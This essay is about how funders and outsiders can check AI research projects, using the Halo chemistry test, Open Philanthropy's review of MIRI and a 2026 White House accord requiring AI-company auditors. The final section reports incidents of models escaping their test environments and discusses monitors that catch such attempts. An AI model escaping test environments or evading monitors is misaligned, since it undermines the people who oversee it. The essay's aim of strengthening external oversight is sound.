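Cycorp had already taken one demanding outside test, the Halo Pilot, which began in 2002. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave Cycorp and two other teams four months to build a system that could answer questions from a college-level chemistry exam. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, by the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group, explains that Vulcan posed the problem, paid for the work and ran the test. The group, which also took part, thought that "every research field should periodically take a test".

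The teams received 70 pages of a textbook and 50 sample questions, and then faced questions they had not seen. Vulcan deliberately allowed only four months, too little time to rebuild the systems, because it wanted to learn what existing ones could do. The three systems answered between 30 and 50 per cent of the questions correctly, about as well as the median human candidate. The graders rarely found an error in Cyc's explanations but marked them down because the many trivial steps made the chemistry hard to find.

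This was a respectable result, and the test was hard to fake. But the test measured how quickly a team could encode part of a textbook, so a system could do well on it without containing everyday facts, such as that the sky is blue.

### Simple rivals and missing parts

A good score means little until you know what a much simpler method would have scored, and any outsider can ask for that comparison. Google DeepMind's researchers compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, and the result changed their plans. On R-Judge, even a program that always answered "unsafe" beat several models.

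A long project should be compared with the rivals that will exist when it ends. In 1982, a Japanese official could have asked how fast ordinary computers would be in ten years. If speed doubled every 18 months, they would be about 100 times faster. ICOT's special machines had to beat those future computers, and commercial computers soon overtook them.

This check would have counted against neural networks, which lost to simpler methods for years. An outsider should also ask how the performance gap changes as both methods get more data or bigger computers. LeCun had predicted that more data would favour neural networks, and the results of the 2012 ImageNet contest supported his prediction.

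If a project claims that one component makes its system special, an outsider can ask the team to remove the component and run the system again. Halo provided a rough version of this test for Cyc. Cycorp drew on thousands of concepts from its existing knowledge base, while one of its rivals, Ontoprise, started from scratch. All three teams scored between 30 and 50 per cent, so almost 20 years of work on common sense can't have put Cycorp more than 20 percentage points ahead. This is only suggestive, because the teams also differed in their software and staff, and a chemistry exam may be a poor test of the benefits of common sense. The comparison that Cycorp never published for the Cleveland Clinic would have been better evidence, because only the common-sense layer would have changed.

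Removing a part to see whether it matters can also mislead. The system may crash for a trivial reason, or two parts may do the same job, so that neither seems to matter when the team removes only one. Usually only the project's own staff can remove a part, but an outsider can at least choose the questions and ask to see every result.

### Paying for a technical review

Some work is too specialised for a funder to check alone, so it has to pay people who understand the work. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, it asked whether solving the problems MIRI was working on would reduce the risk from AI and, separately, how much progress MIRI had made on them. Its own advisers considered both questions. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help assess progress, since an academic can judge a proof without having any view on the future of AI.

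Qualified, independent reviewers were hard to find. One paper was so specialised that Open Philanthropy could find only one outside academic to review it. Paul Christiano, the adviser who knew the subject best, may have worked with MIRI on some of its older papers, which was one reason for reviewing recent ones. To let other people judge the reasoning, Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers, without naming the reviewers.

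MIRI had forecast that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed either way. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to the reviewers and called their comments a very valuable record. MIRI generally found the criticisms reasonable or thought they would take a longer conversation to settle. It conceded that its papers might have explained the work badly, but suggested that readers might also be unable to judge the results' importance from the papers alone.

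Suppose that reviewers would be unimpressed 90 per cent of the time if MIRI had made little progress, and 80 per cent of the time if it had made a lot. By the formula for weighing signs, an unimpressed review would then lower a 20 per cent chance of substantial progress only to about 18 per cent, and the funder would learn almost nothing from the dozen people it paid. If a team forecasts that reviewers will probably be unimpressed even by substantial progress, the funder should ask what would allow them to tell the difference, and pay for that. It might learn more from a week of conversation with two reviewers than from eight written reports.

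Open Philanthropy also set a condition in advance, writing in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It renewed the grant a year later, after the favourable outside review of logical induction. A donor who cannot judge the mathematics can still check whether a funder set such a condition and kept to it.

### Secret work

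Sometimes a team has a good reason not to publish, as the Singularity Institute believed it had. If sound and failing projects are equally likely to keep their work secret, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent. A donor who would not fund a project at that chance has no more reason to fund it because the work is secret.

Confidential review is the best available compromise because it lets a funder learn something about the work without releasing it. Open Philanthropy used it for logical induction in 2016. Researchers presented the result in person to Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey, who each wrote a review for the funder.

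Other donors had to trust two people who were already close to the subject. A funder could make such a review more credible by adding a reviewer with no ties to the team and publishing the verdict without the details. The team could also leave a sealed, dated forecast with a third party, who would open it after a few years. This would keep the method private while preventing the team from quietly revising its account of what it had expected to achieve. MIRI's private research programme, which ended in 2020, would have suited both.

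### Theory and distant goals

An outsider cannot try out a theory, but can often follow the facts that determine whether it is relevant. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theory was least likely to help if deep learning succeeded soon. A donor who could not understand the papers could still watch which kind of AI the leading companies were building. A theorist should be able to say which kinds of system the theory would apply to, and a donor can then check every year whether anyone is building them.

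Checking a project is harder when nobody can test its goal until the finished system exists. In the 2011 conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn edited, Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that nobody involved knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He said people can understand a bomb so poorly that their ideas won't help the squad when it comes, and that they should then work on something else. Tallinn thought the stakes were too high for that, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that the institute's work could not be useful.

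A team can try its methods on weaker systems and write down beforehand what it expects. An outsider learns more from these tests when a method fails than when it works. Suppose that 95 per cent of sound methods work on a weak system, as do 80 per cent of methods that would later fail on a strong one. If an outsider initially gives a method a 20 per cent chance of being sound, a success raises that chance to only about 23 per cent, while a failure cuts it to about 6 per cent.

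Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give little credit for good behaviour in weak systems, but developers can reasonably reply that alignment tests on today's systems are still worth running because they eliminate bad methods early.

If a team can't name any result on a weaker system that would count against its approach, an outsider can judge the approach only by the team's arguments and reputation. Those may still justify a small grant, particularly when few others are working on the problem, but they are a poor reason to believe the problem is under control.

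### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six large AI companies have now agreed to let outsiders examine some of their work. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

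- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and tries to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from everyone involved.

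The emphasis on hacking followed a series of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have not agreed when the auditors must finish.

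The commitments are voluntary, though President Trump called them morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company will therefore hire its own auditor, who may worry about losing the contract. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but until those exist, two auditors could approve quite different things.

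Even the auditors' job is a little unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The accord itself gives the auditor the narrower task of assessing whether the company's controls work, and those controls could be excellent even if the model would be unsafe without them.

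Neither version covers whether a company's alignment research is on course. Suppose a company has a monitor that should catch 95 per cent of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. An auditor can stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitor catches. This is a real outside test, and a company that fails it has a specific problem to fix. But the same company might be spending most of its research budget on a safety benchmark that mainly measures capability, and a flawless audit of the monitor could miss this.

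To find that out, somebody would have to ask the company what its alignment research was meant to achieve and by when, and then compare the results with a simple baseline. Auditors would be well placed to do this because they will already be inside the companies, but the accord doesn't require them to. Until someone does, a clean audit should make the public more confident in a company's safeguards but not in its plans for aligning much more powerful AI.
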